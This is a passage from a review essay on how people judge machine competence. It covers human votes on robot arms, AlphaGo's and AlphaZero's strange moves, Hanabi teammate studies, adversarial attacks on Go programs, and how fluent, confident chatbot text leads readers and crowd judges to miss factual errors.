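How natural a robot's walk looks may therefore be a better guide to how well it crosses an empty floor than to how well it responds when somebody bumps into it. A viewer asked only whether a robot is "competent" has to guess which of these abilities the question is about.

### Where votes and success scores part

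When roboticists compare robot arms, a success rate leaves out how the arm did the job, while a human vote may give its manner too much weight. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of evidence at seven universities. An evaluator chose a task, ran two unidentified control programs one after the other, and scored each one's progress from 0 to 100. The evaluator then voted for one and wrote down why.

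In 11 percent of the comparisons, the vote did not match the progress scores. This includes cases where the scores were tied but the evaluator still had a preference, so outright reversals were rarer. The researchers let evaluators decide what to base their preference on, so a vote could mean that one program seemed more able, or only that the evaluator liked how it worked.

Atreya and colleagues include seven of the explanations evaluators gave when two programs had equal scores. Some evaluators noticed differences in the result that the scores didn't reflect. For example, neither program succeeded in putting a cloth on a screwdriver, but one left the cloth closer to the right place. Other evaluators disliked how an arm had succeeded. One preferred an arm that moved quickly after hesitating at first to one that was sluggish throughout. Another favoured the arm with "more decisive motions"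 because the other had "solved the task by chance after multiple attempts".

That last one is a sensible reason to doubt a program's competence. Suppose an arm's grasp works 30 percent of the time. Given three tries, the arm will pick up the object in 66 percent of runs (1 − 0.7³). In a single run, it could easily earn the same score as an arm whose grasp almost always works, and the fumbling would be the only sign of the difference. The preference for speed is harder to interpret, since a slow arm may be just as reliable. The seven explanations were chosen by the researchers as illustrations, so they can't show how often evaluators used either reason.

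Over many comparisons, votes and progress scores mostly produce the same ranking. Atreya and colleagues built a reference ranking from the average progress scores of 4,284 runs, and rankings based on votes matched it better than a conventional set of tests did. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,749 votes from online workers who watched pairs of simulated robots. The votes ranked six control programs in the same order as automated progress scores, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. Rankings could match even if voters favoured smooth motion, because the programs may have differed so much in ability that this preference did not change the order.

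### Is smoothness part of doing a job well?

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) measured movement quality directly, so its results help show whether evaluators are right to care about it. The study tested six control programs on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a tray and packing a box. Besides success, it recorded 13 measures for each task, including collisions, dropped objects, the distance the hands travelled and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

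The program with the highest success rate came first on 34 of the 104 other comparisons, or 33 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor guide to overall quality. But a program picked at random from the six would come first about 17 percent of the time, about half as often, so success and the other qualities are somewhat related.

The results for smoothness are also mixed. A program called ACT moved the most smoothly, with the lowest jerk in all eight jobs. It had the first or second highest success rate in seven of them, but the highest in only one. At turning a valve, ACT succeeded 36 percent of the time, while a program called Pi-0.5 succeeded 72 percent of the time with three times the jerk. In this group, smoothness was a fair sign that a program was among the better ones, but it did not reliably identify the best.

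The programs moved the robot hands with less jerk than human operators did in 26 of 48 comparisons, although the people finished several times faster. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower jerk to the way learned programs smooth their actions. People steering a robot remotely make small corrections that add jerk, so some jerkiness can come from careful control.

Rough movement can still indicate a problem that the success rate doesn't measure. Two programs stacked blocks successfully in 4 and 6 percent of attempts, but the first made the robot collide with itself 23.6 times per attempt and the second 2.0 times. At packing a box, Pi-0.5 and ACT had similar success rates (54 and 48 percent), but Pi-0.5 moved the robot's hands 2.7 times as far. An evaluator who marks a program down for flailing may be noticing a risk of damage or wasted effort, which is a fair reason if the vote is supposed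 to measure the quality of the work. The evaluator is biased if they conclude that the program will fail more often when the success rates show otherwise.

### A missing experiment

No study appears to have asked people to rate the competence of an odd-looking gait and a natural-looking one that perform equally well on objective measures. Chaikovskaya and colleagues asked about naturalness and coordination, and the RoboArena evaluators voted on preference. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 study of robot handwriting, notes that researchers have explored human judgements of robot motion much less than objective measures of performance. There is good evidence that a natural gait is an unreliable cue to how well a robot resists a push, but we don't yet know whether viewers rely on that cue, or how heavily.

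The G1 controllers would suit such an experiment. The task-only controller and Predictive Style Matching fall at nearly the same rate, look very different and can follow the same speed commands. Matching their speed matters because speed changes both the movements and the forces involved in walking (*Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, 2026). Researchers could show people clips of the two robots walking undisturbed and ask how often each would fall if pushed. If viewers expected the stiffer robot to fall more, they would be underestimating it relative to the other. Adding a clip of the controller that copies recordings, which is the most likely to fall, would test whether viewers also trust that robot.

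## Game-playing systems whose good moves looked like mistakes

People who watch a machine play a game can usually check their impression of its skill against the result, which doesn't depend on how the play looked. Someone who thinks a robot walks oddly, by contrast, may never find out how well it copes with a push. The best-known example of people underestimating a machine, AlphaGo's move 37, also comes from a game.

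### How far a win can vindicate a strange move

In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move in a largely open area of the board that one English-language commentator called very surprising and the other thought was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture later called it "a moment of inspiration" that went against all conventional teaching. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo "merely a machine" until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative.

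The one in ten thousand figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google's statement after the match, which appears on the website History of Information, gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game AlphaGo lost. When a human professional plays a move that almost no other professional would, it is probably a mistake, so the commentators had some reason for their first reaction. In lens model terms, they gave the move's unusualness the weight that is appropriate for judging human players.

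A strong player can win despite a mistake, so winning a game does not prove that every odd move in it was good. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) mentions an odd move near the start of the fifth game that looked like a mistake but may have been a good new idea. Lee resigned that game after 280 moves, with the commentators unsure who was ahead until very late, and the result did not show whether the move had helped AlphaGo. The case for move 37 is stronger because, as Hassabis recalls, the stone turned out to be where AlphaGo needed it.

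Move 37 is famous partly because it worked. Strange moves that lose a few points rarely become famous, so we can't use famous examples to estimate how often experts misjudge a program. Measuring this would require collecting every move that commentators called a mistake during live games and checking each one with a stronger program.

Chess endgames allow an even stricter check. Databases contain perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces, so a player who calls one of these moves a blunder is certainly wrong. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* that these perfect moves can look "outright weird" to people. They argue that whether a move looks good depends on how humans see chess as well as on chess itself.

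### A partner that nobody wanted

Go commentators only watch the machine play, but in the card game Hanabi a person has to rely on it as a partner. A move the person can't interpret can lower their shared score.

Players in Hanabi see their partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered from 1 to 5, and in the two-player version each player holds five cards. The players work together to build a pile in each colour, starting with the 1. Their score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, but discarding a card restores one. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

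With so little communication, players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint. Experienced players might take a hint about a newly drawn card as a request to play it at once, even if they do not yet know both its colour and number.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people played Hanabi with two programs, SmartBot and Other-Play. SmartBot follows rules written by a person. Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, using a method meant to stop it from developing codes that a new partner could not understand. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each bot, without knowing which was which, and the researchers varied the order.

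The choice of bot made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and felt that it understood them better.

Participants significantly favoured SmartBot on both questions about competence, which asked which bot was "the better Hanabi player" and which understood the game better. After individual games, however, their ratings of the statement "The agent is playing poorly" did not differ significantly between the two bots and had no significant correlation with the score. One possible reason is that direct comparisons bring out small differences. Another is that by the end, people who disliked Other-Play marked it down on every question, including the ones about skill.

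Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored much higher with Other-Play. Three people scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, despite knowing their scores. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Luck probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers picked out these players for their high scores and the cards were dealt at random.

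It is harder to say whether participants underestimated Other-Play. Hanabi players share one score, and a person may have to work harder to get the same score with one bot than with another. Participants' ratings of mental workload did not favour either bot, but their comments suggest that those who found the workload low with Other-Play had often given up trying to cooperate. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

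Other-Play's training also left it with habits that do not suit human partners. Its method assumes that the partner has trained for the same kind of cooperation, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. Some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. The hint is useful to a partner who knows this code, but a person only learns which cards are that colour, so the turn can be wasted. A player who objects to the move may be right that Other-Play is a poor partner for people, but still underestimate how well it can play with other programs.

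The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play significantly lower than the 10 novices did on questions such as whether the team was playing well and whether they felt comfortable with the bot. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly, and the novices rated the two bots about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They also note that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot (0.25) but not in games with Other-Play (0.19). However, the difference between these correlations is too small to support their explanation.

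### The moves that people objected to

The same group ran a larger experiment with more bots, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They tested eight bots, including one that moved at random. Each of the 241 players played four games with one bot and four with another, and marked the moves they disliked. The analysis excluded the first game with each bot. The main measure was a teamwork rating from 0 to 35, which combined answers about trust, predictability, mutual understanding and similar matters.

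This rating doesn't measure perceived competence. Participants rated whether "The bot is playing well", but the researchers left that answer out of the total. They also asked which bot was the better Hanabi player, but combined the answer with six others about preference, trust and ease of working together. The follow-up therefore can't confirm the 2021 result on which bot seemed to play better.

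The team's score only weakly predicted the teamwork rating. Without the random bot, the correlation was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. On average, the rating was only about 2 points higher when the score was 10 points higher. Including the random bot raised the correlation to 0.35, since people could tell that a partner who lost almost immediately was a bad one.

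The researchers also measured how often each bot made moves that look irrational even to someone thinking only one turn ahead. Examples are discarding a card when the bot's information shows that it could be played, and playing a card when that information shows that the play will fail. The table gives these rates for four of the bots, along with their average scores when playing with copies of themselves and with other programs.

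| Bot | Score with a copy | Score with other programs | Turns discarding a playable card | Turns playing an unplayable card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play (learned) | 23.9 | 16.4 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Off-Belief, level 4 (learned) | 24.2 | 13.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| SmartBot (rules) | 23.3 | 10.4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| HolmesBot (rules) | 20.7 | 6.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Ratings fell most steeply as bots discarded more playable cards. Siu and colleagues calculate that a bot's teamwork rating would fall by 9 points if it did this on an extra 1 percent of its turns. But apart from the random bot, every bot they tested with people did it on 0.5 percent of turns or fewer, so the calculation goes well beyond the data. It also rests on only seven bots, which differed in many other ways. Discarding playable cards can't explain why people disliked Other-Play in 2021, because SmartBot does it more often. Other-Play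 plays more cards that are bound to fail, which may have contributed.

Better evidence comes from a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which participants could press at any time. In 13 percent of the presses that followed a discard, the bot had thrown away a card it could have known was playable. When participants pressed the button after the bot played a card, 43 percent of the presses were for cards the bot could have known would fail. Such moves are rare, so they drew far more than their share of complaints, and people were right to object to them.

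Siu and colleagues did not sort the remaining 87 percent of complaints about discards and 57 percent of those about played cards. Some of these moves were probably other kinds of mistakes, such as throwing away the last copy of a card the team needed. Others may have been sensible moves that the person did not understand. At least 13 percent of the complaints about discards and 43 percent of those about played cards were therefore about real errors, but the true shares could be much higher.

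The follow-up also gives a confusing account of the two original bots. It describes their teamwork ratings as comparable and adds that this largely supports the 2021 study, which had "found the same relationship". But the 2021 study found a clear preference for SmartBot, even though the two bots had similar scores.

The two sets of ratings may still be compatible. Most of the 2021 participants were experienced players, but only 93 of the 241 people in the follow-up rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7. If novices rate the bots alike and experts prefer SmartBot, a group with more novices should show a smaller gap. Siu and colleagues do not report the ratings by experience, so this explanation is untested.

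Some of the highest ratings went to the Off-Belief bots, which also learned by reinforcement, so people did not dislike learned bots in general. The Off-Belief bots start from a strategy that relies on the facts of the game instead of guesses about a partner's habits. Consistent with these ratings, they scored better with people than Other-Play did, even though Other-Play scored better with unfamiliar programs.

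### Why people may prefer a weaker player

*Hanabi* players share a score, so each benefits from a skilled partner, but in other games a skilled player can harm you. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

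The researchers trained selfish agents, which grabbed every coin, and prosocial ones, which mostly left the other player's coins alone. They also made a second version of each in which random moves replaced, on average, half of the agent's own. In the first experiment, 101 people played with all four agents. They rated the original agents as more competent than the versions with random moves, and the prosocial agents as warmer than the selfish ones.

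Erratic movement was a valid sign of low competence in this game, because random moves made the agents collect fewer coins. One participant described an agent that "wasn't very smart" and "moved so erratically", and felt bad about stealing its coins.

People preferred agents they considered warm (an odds ratio of 2.23, where a value above 1 means that a higher rating made the preference more likely). At a given level of warmth, they were less likely to prefer an agent they considered competent (0.78). McKee and colleagues had not expected this, but it makes sense if a competent rival takes more of your coins. Between the two selfish agents, people preferred the erratic one.

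In another of the experiments, 301 people each played with one agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. Perceived warmth predicted their choice, while perceived competence had no significant relationship with it (p = 0.88). So people's choice of a game-playing partner can't be used to measure how skilled they think it is, and in a game like Coins they may even prefer an agent they judge less skilled.

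### Two ways to read smooth movement

Coins changed both skill and how the behaviour looked, but a video-game experiment came closer to changing only how it looked. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues trained three agents to run to a target in a three-dimensional game, and all of them learned to reach it in about 60 steps on average. The two agents rewarded mainly for getting there quickly tended to swing the camera around, bump into walls and sometimes move more slowly than expected.

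The third agent also lost reward for those habits, and it could turn by smaller amounts. Judges then watched pairs of videos, one of a person playing and one of an agent, and chose the player that moved more like a human would in the real world. They typically identified the human in 83 percent of the trials with each of the first two agents, but in only 50 percent with the third, the rate expected from guessing.

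The judges were asked about humanlikeness, not skill, but their reasons are still useful here. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smooth movement equally often, but the accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a human. The inaccurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person. One judge saw a brief collision with a wall as the kind of thing people do when distracted.

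Two people can therefore notice the same cue, weigh it equally and reach opposite answers. Who is right depends on the machine. Assuming that the jerkier player was the machine worked for the first two agents, but could fail for one trained to move smoothly. So judging a machine humanlike may also conflict with judging it competent. Someone who expects machines to be flawless could watch a smooth run, decide that a computer was playing and rate it highly for that reason.

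The judges reported the same median uncertainty for the third agent as for one of the first two, although they were far less accurate about the third. Familiarity with games made no significant difference to their accuracy. Milani and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone knows how people walk and run, so experience of games adds little. Fewer people know Hanabi's conventions, which may be why experience affected opinions of Other-Play so much.

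### Grandmasters learn from strange moves

Experts can get used to a style of play that first seems strange. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether four leading chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero had already proved its strength in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

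The researchers represented each idea as a pattern in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network and searched for simple patterns associated with its choice of plan. They kept only the patterns that another program could learn from and that contained something missing from human games. They then found chess positions in which each idea mattered and turned these positions into puzzles, counting AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

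Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards.

The grandmasters' comments show what had put them off. In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which beginners learn not to do. The grandmaster called the plan "not natural" but could see that it gained space and opened lines of attack. In another, most players would have continued attacking on the side of the board where their pieces already stood. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side, which was the only way to keep an advantage according to its calculations. The researchers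 think that human players follow general rules, such as getting the king to safety early, and so overlook moves that break these rules for a good reason.

The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and with so few puzzles, a few lucky answers would noticeably affect the scores. The players may also have learned to guess AlphaZero's move without fully understanding the reason for it. In their notes on the final puzzles, they often mentioned its move and then chose another. On at least one idea, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying the idea and missed a similar move afterwards.

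The experts did not accept every strange move, even after seeing the explanation. In one drawn position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn, which forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", pointing out that other moves carried no risk and would have given a human opponent the chance to go wrong. His criticism is right for games against a person, but AlphaZero is trained on the assumption that its opponent is equally strong, so nothing in its training favours one drawing move over another.

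Chess players may be getting used to AlphaZero's style. Miller and colleagues report anecdotally that top players have begun pushing their edge pawns more often, as AlphaZero does. They expect its play to look less alien as people adopt more of its ideas. If so, how strange a move looks depends partly on when someone sees it, and commentators today might not take AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake.

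### Strong programs that lose to weak-looking play

Impressive play can also lead people to overestimate a program. AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee. In the fourth, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78, which "appeared to put the machine on tilt", according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Anyone who judged AlphaGo by the first three games would have had little warning of this.

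In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. It won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo was running at a superhuman level, although it did not play Go well. Its most effective method was to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones and then surround KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Capturing such a ring takes many slow moves that a strong human opponent would notice and answer.

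An observer could easily misjudge both programs. KataGo's wins against strong players are evidence that it plays ordinary games well, but not that it can handle every position. The attacker's clumsy play is a fair sign that it is weak at Go in general, but a very poor guide to who will win this match.

A single strength score would also mislead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an attacker that beats KataGo 97 percent of the time is rated about 3.5 points above it. If KataGo in turn beats a human professional 97 percent of the time, the model puts the attacker 7 points above the professional and predicts that it will win 99.9 percent of their games. That prediction is clearly wrong, because the attacker does not play Go well. The model uses one number for a player's strength against everybody, which doesn't work for a program built to exploit one opponent. Measuring programs by their results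 avoids judging moves by how they look, but the results still depend on which opponents a program has faced.

The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried to defend KataGo by training it on positions that contained the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same encircling trick.

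## Fluent, confident text and the errors that readers miss

Unlike a game of Go, a chatbot's answer has no final score, so a person who asks about chest pain often has little but the text to judge it by. Language models write fluently whether or not their facts are right, so readers can be misled if they treat fluency as a sign of accuracy.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a piece of information. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists five things people consider when they decide whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they already know, is consistent and plausible, is supported by evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. People can judge each of these by thinking through the details, which takes effort, or by how easy the claim is to process.

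In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements that a certain city was in a certain country, written in coloured text on a white background. Students more often judged a statement true when it was in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, than when it was in a paler or less visible colour. Rhyme has a similar effect. *The Moses illusion* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept "woes unite foes" than a version that meant the same but did not rhyme.

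People also like things better when they are easy to perceive, as Wänke and Hansen (2015) note in *Relative Processing Fluency*. So an experimenter who asks only which of two texts people prefer can't tell whether they believed the smoother one or just enjoyed it.

Oppenheimer (2006) reports in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* that most undergraduates admit to choosing complicated words to seem intelligent. His experiments suggest that this backfires. The more needlessly complex a text was, the less intelligent readers thought its author, however good the original essay. The difficulty of reading seems to explain this, since a hard-to-read font also lowered ratings of the author's intelligence. But when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected for it. People can evidently discount fluency when they notice its cause, so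 readers who remember that chatbots nearly always write smoothly could do the same.

### Good language without knowledge

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) point out that people draw on their knowledge, reasoning and goals when they speak, so listeners get used to treating speech as evidence of thought. They call it a fallacy to assume that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to get things done and also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and social understanding.

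Brain research supports the distinction. The brain's language areas respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or reason logically. People with global aphasia lose nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect, so judging their thinking by their speech would badly underestimate it.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models up to GPT-4 had nearly mastered English grammar but were unreliable at reasoning. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but the paper's examples still show why fluency has become a poor cue to competence. Given the words "The meaning of life is", a neural network from before GPT-2 wrote nonsense. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote text that could pass for a person's. Readers could once use grammar to tell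 stronger models from weaker ones, but they can't when all the models write grammatically. Good grammar also doesn't show which of a model's answers are right.

### Answers with deliberate mistakes

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) examined how much factual errors matter to readers. Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each, covering six kinds of answer at lengths of about 100 and 50 words. One kind was correct and well written. Three others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. The last two imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammatical mistakes, but had no deliberate factual errors.

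The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Some major errors were absurd, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and corrected any that did not have the intended faults.

They then paired every kind of answer with every other, for each question and in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. Online crowd workers, 377 in all, picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. The language models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the answers. Twenty "expert" judges, whom Wu and Aji chose for their education and their English, not for knowledge of the topics, assessed a sample of 200 comparisons.

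The results are Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. The average is 1000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
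| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with several major factual errors 55 points above short correct ones and 10 points above ungrammatical ones. If ties count as half a win, the long answers would win 58 and 51 percent of the time, which is a modest preference over the short answers and almost no preference over the ungrammatical ones. Experts instead rated the short correct answers 137 points above the long ones with major errors, and the ungrammatical answers 216 points above them, although they still preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one. The two language models ranked the answers with major errors below the short correct ones but above the ungrammatical ones.

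Crowd workers took 121 points off a correct answer for being short, close to the experts' 133. For several major errors they took off only 66 points, while the experts took off 270. The crowd evidently noticed length and paid far less attention to facts. Careless clicking could explain why the crowd's ratings are all fairly close to 1000, but it should have shrunk the penalty for every fault by a similar proportion. The experts' ratings are less precise because they come from so few comparisons.

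### Whether a short answer is really worse

Readers may have good reasons to prefer the longer answer. A hundred words usually contain more help than fifty, and broken English takes more effort to read. A judge choosing the better of two answers might notice an error in one and still find it more useful overall. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that people often judged language models' answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, and that patients often appreciated the extra detail.

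Wu and Aji's data avoid this objection in one comparison, between short, grammatical answers that differ only in their facts. Neither length nor language gives a reason to prefer the wrong answer. Crowd workers rated the correct answers 970 and those with several major errors 937. At that gap, they would prefer the correct answer just 55 percent of the time.

Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which considerably improved GPT-4's assessments. In its overall judgements, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, but on accuracy alone it rated the short correct ones 165 points higher. It rated answers with bad grammar 90 points below those with several major errors overall, but 224 points above them on accuracy.

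Crowd workers did not improve when they scored accuracy separately. They rated the short correct answers 963 and the short answers with several major errors 955. This suggests that in their overall votes they had mostly missed the errors, or had not looked for them, rather than knowingly traded accuracy for detail. Separate scores can help judges who notice errors but give them too little weight, but not judges who miss the errors.

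Whether a judge sees answers one at a time or side by side may also matter. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested language models on answers to science questions. They used F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.67 when it looked for errors in one answer at a time and 0.53 when it compared two answers side by side. Style still affects more recent LLM judges. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), changing how scientific ideas were presented, while keeping their content, biased the models' evaluations.

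### How a confident tone hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to report specific errors, so an answer's helpfulness gave them no reason to overlook its mistakes. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and gave how-to advice. To vary the style, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if for a child, or to use technical language as if from an expert. They told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

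The researchers found factual errors most often in the assertive answers, where workers reported them least often. Workers reported errors in 7.1 percent of the cautious answers, 4.3 percent of those written without a style instruction and 2.2 percent of the assertive ones. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found errors in 12.5, 20.3 and 24.6 percent respectively. The workers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but about a tenth of it for assertive ones.

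The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, so a handful of answers could account for the difference between the cautious and assertive ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the figures leave out the many requests that the cautious models refused. Even if the true error rates were equal, though, workers should have reported errors equally often in both styles, but they reported them three times as often in the cautious answers.

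Complexity did not significantly change how often workers reported factual errors (5.1 percent for simple wording and 4.4 percent for complex). More complex answers got somewhat higher quality ratings, which seems to conflict with Oppenheimer's results. However, he made texts needlessly complex and asked about the author's intelligence, while a model told to write like an expert may use technical terms that suit the subject.

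A general impression of an answer can also influence judgements of its factual accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong question, workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though changing the question doesn't make a true statement false.

Other workers rated overall quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), which matters if developers use such ratings to train models. Reported factual errors had little effect on these ratings, but the crowd's error reports were so inaccurate that this result probably understates how much real or noticed errors matter.

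### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Usefulness should not affect this estimate. The researchers compared the estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

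GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of all answers × |average confidence − share correct|)

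If someone is 90 percent confident in every answer and gets 60 percent right, the error is 0.30. The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
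| Calibration error: users, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: users, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, users mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were. Part of this could be because the researchers included an unusually large share of questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o answered 63 percent of the experiment's questions correctly, compared with 85 percent of a larger trivia set, so a participant who expected 85 percent would look overconfident without being wrong about trivia in general. The choice of questions explains less of the overestimate for GPT-3.5, which scored 55 percent in the experiment and 63 percent on the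 larger set, yet whose users had a larger calibration error. Users' discrimination scores show that they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. This is stronger evidence that readers miss errors, because the scores don't depend on knowing a model's average accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, though longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and said how sure it was.

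In this experiment, Steyvers and colleagues assigned the length and wording of explanations regardless of whether the answer was right. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they kept only the cases where it happened to match. Calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows. They had picked cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked well on these data, so the results look somewhat better than they should. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, still better than the 0.59 with ordinary explanations.

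Matched wording made participants better at recognising when to doubt the model, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions, because they lacked the knowledge to replace its answers. People who could look up the doubtful answers might benefit more.

The remedy also depends on discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and puts it at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers would mean also withholding more than half of the correct ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer, and less well calibrated, when it appears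 as their own than when it appears as the user's. Wording that matched their confidence would therefore still sound too sure.

### Later experiments

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 participants to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and half of them were wrong. The participants had finished high school but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

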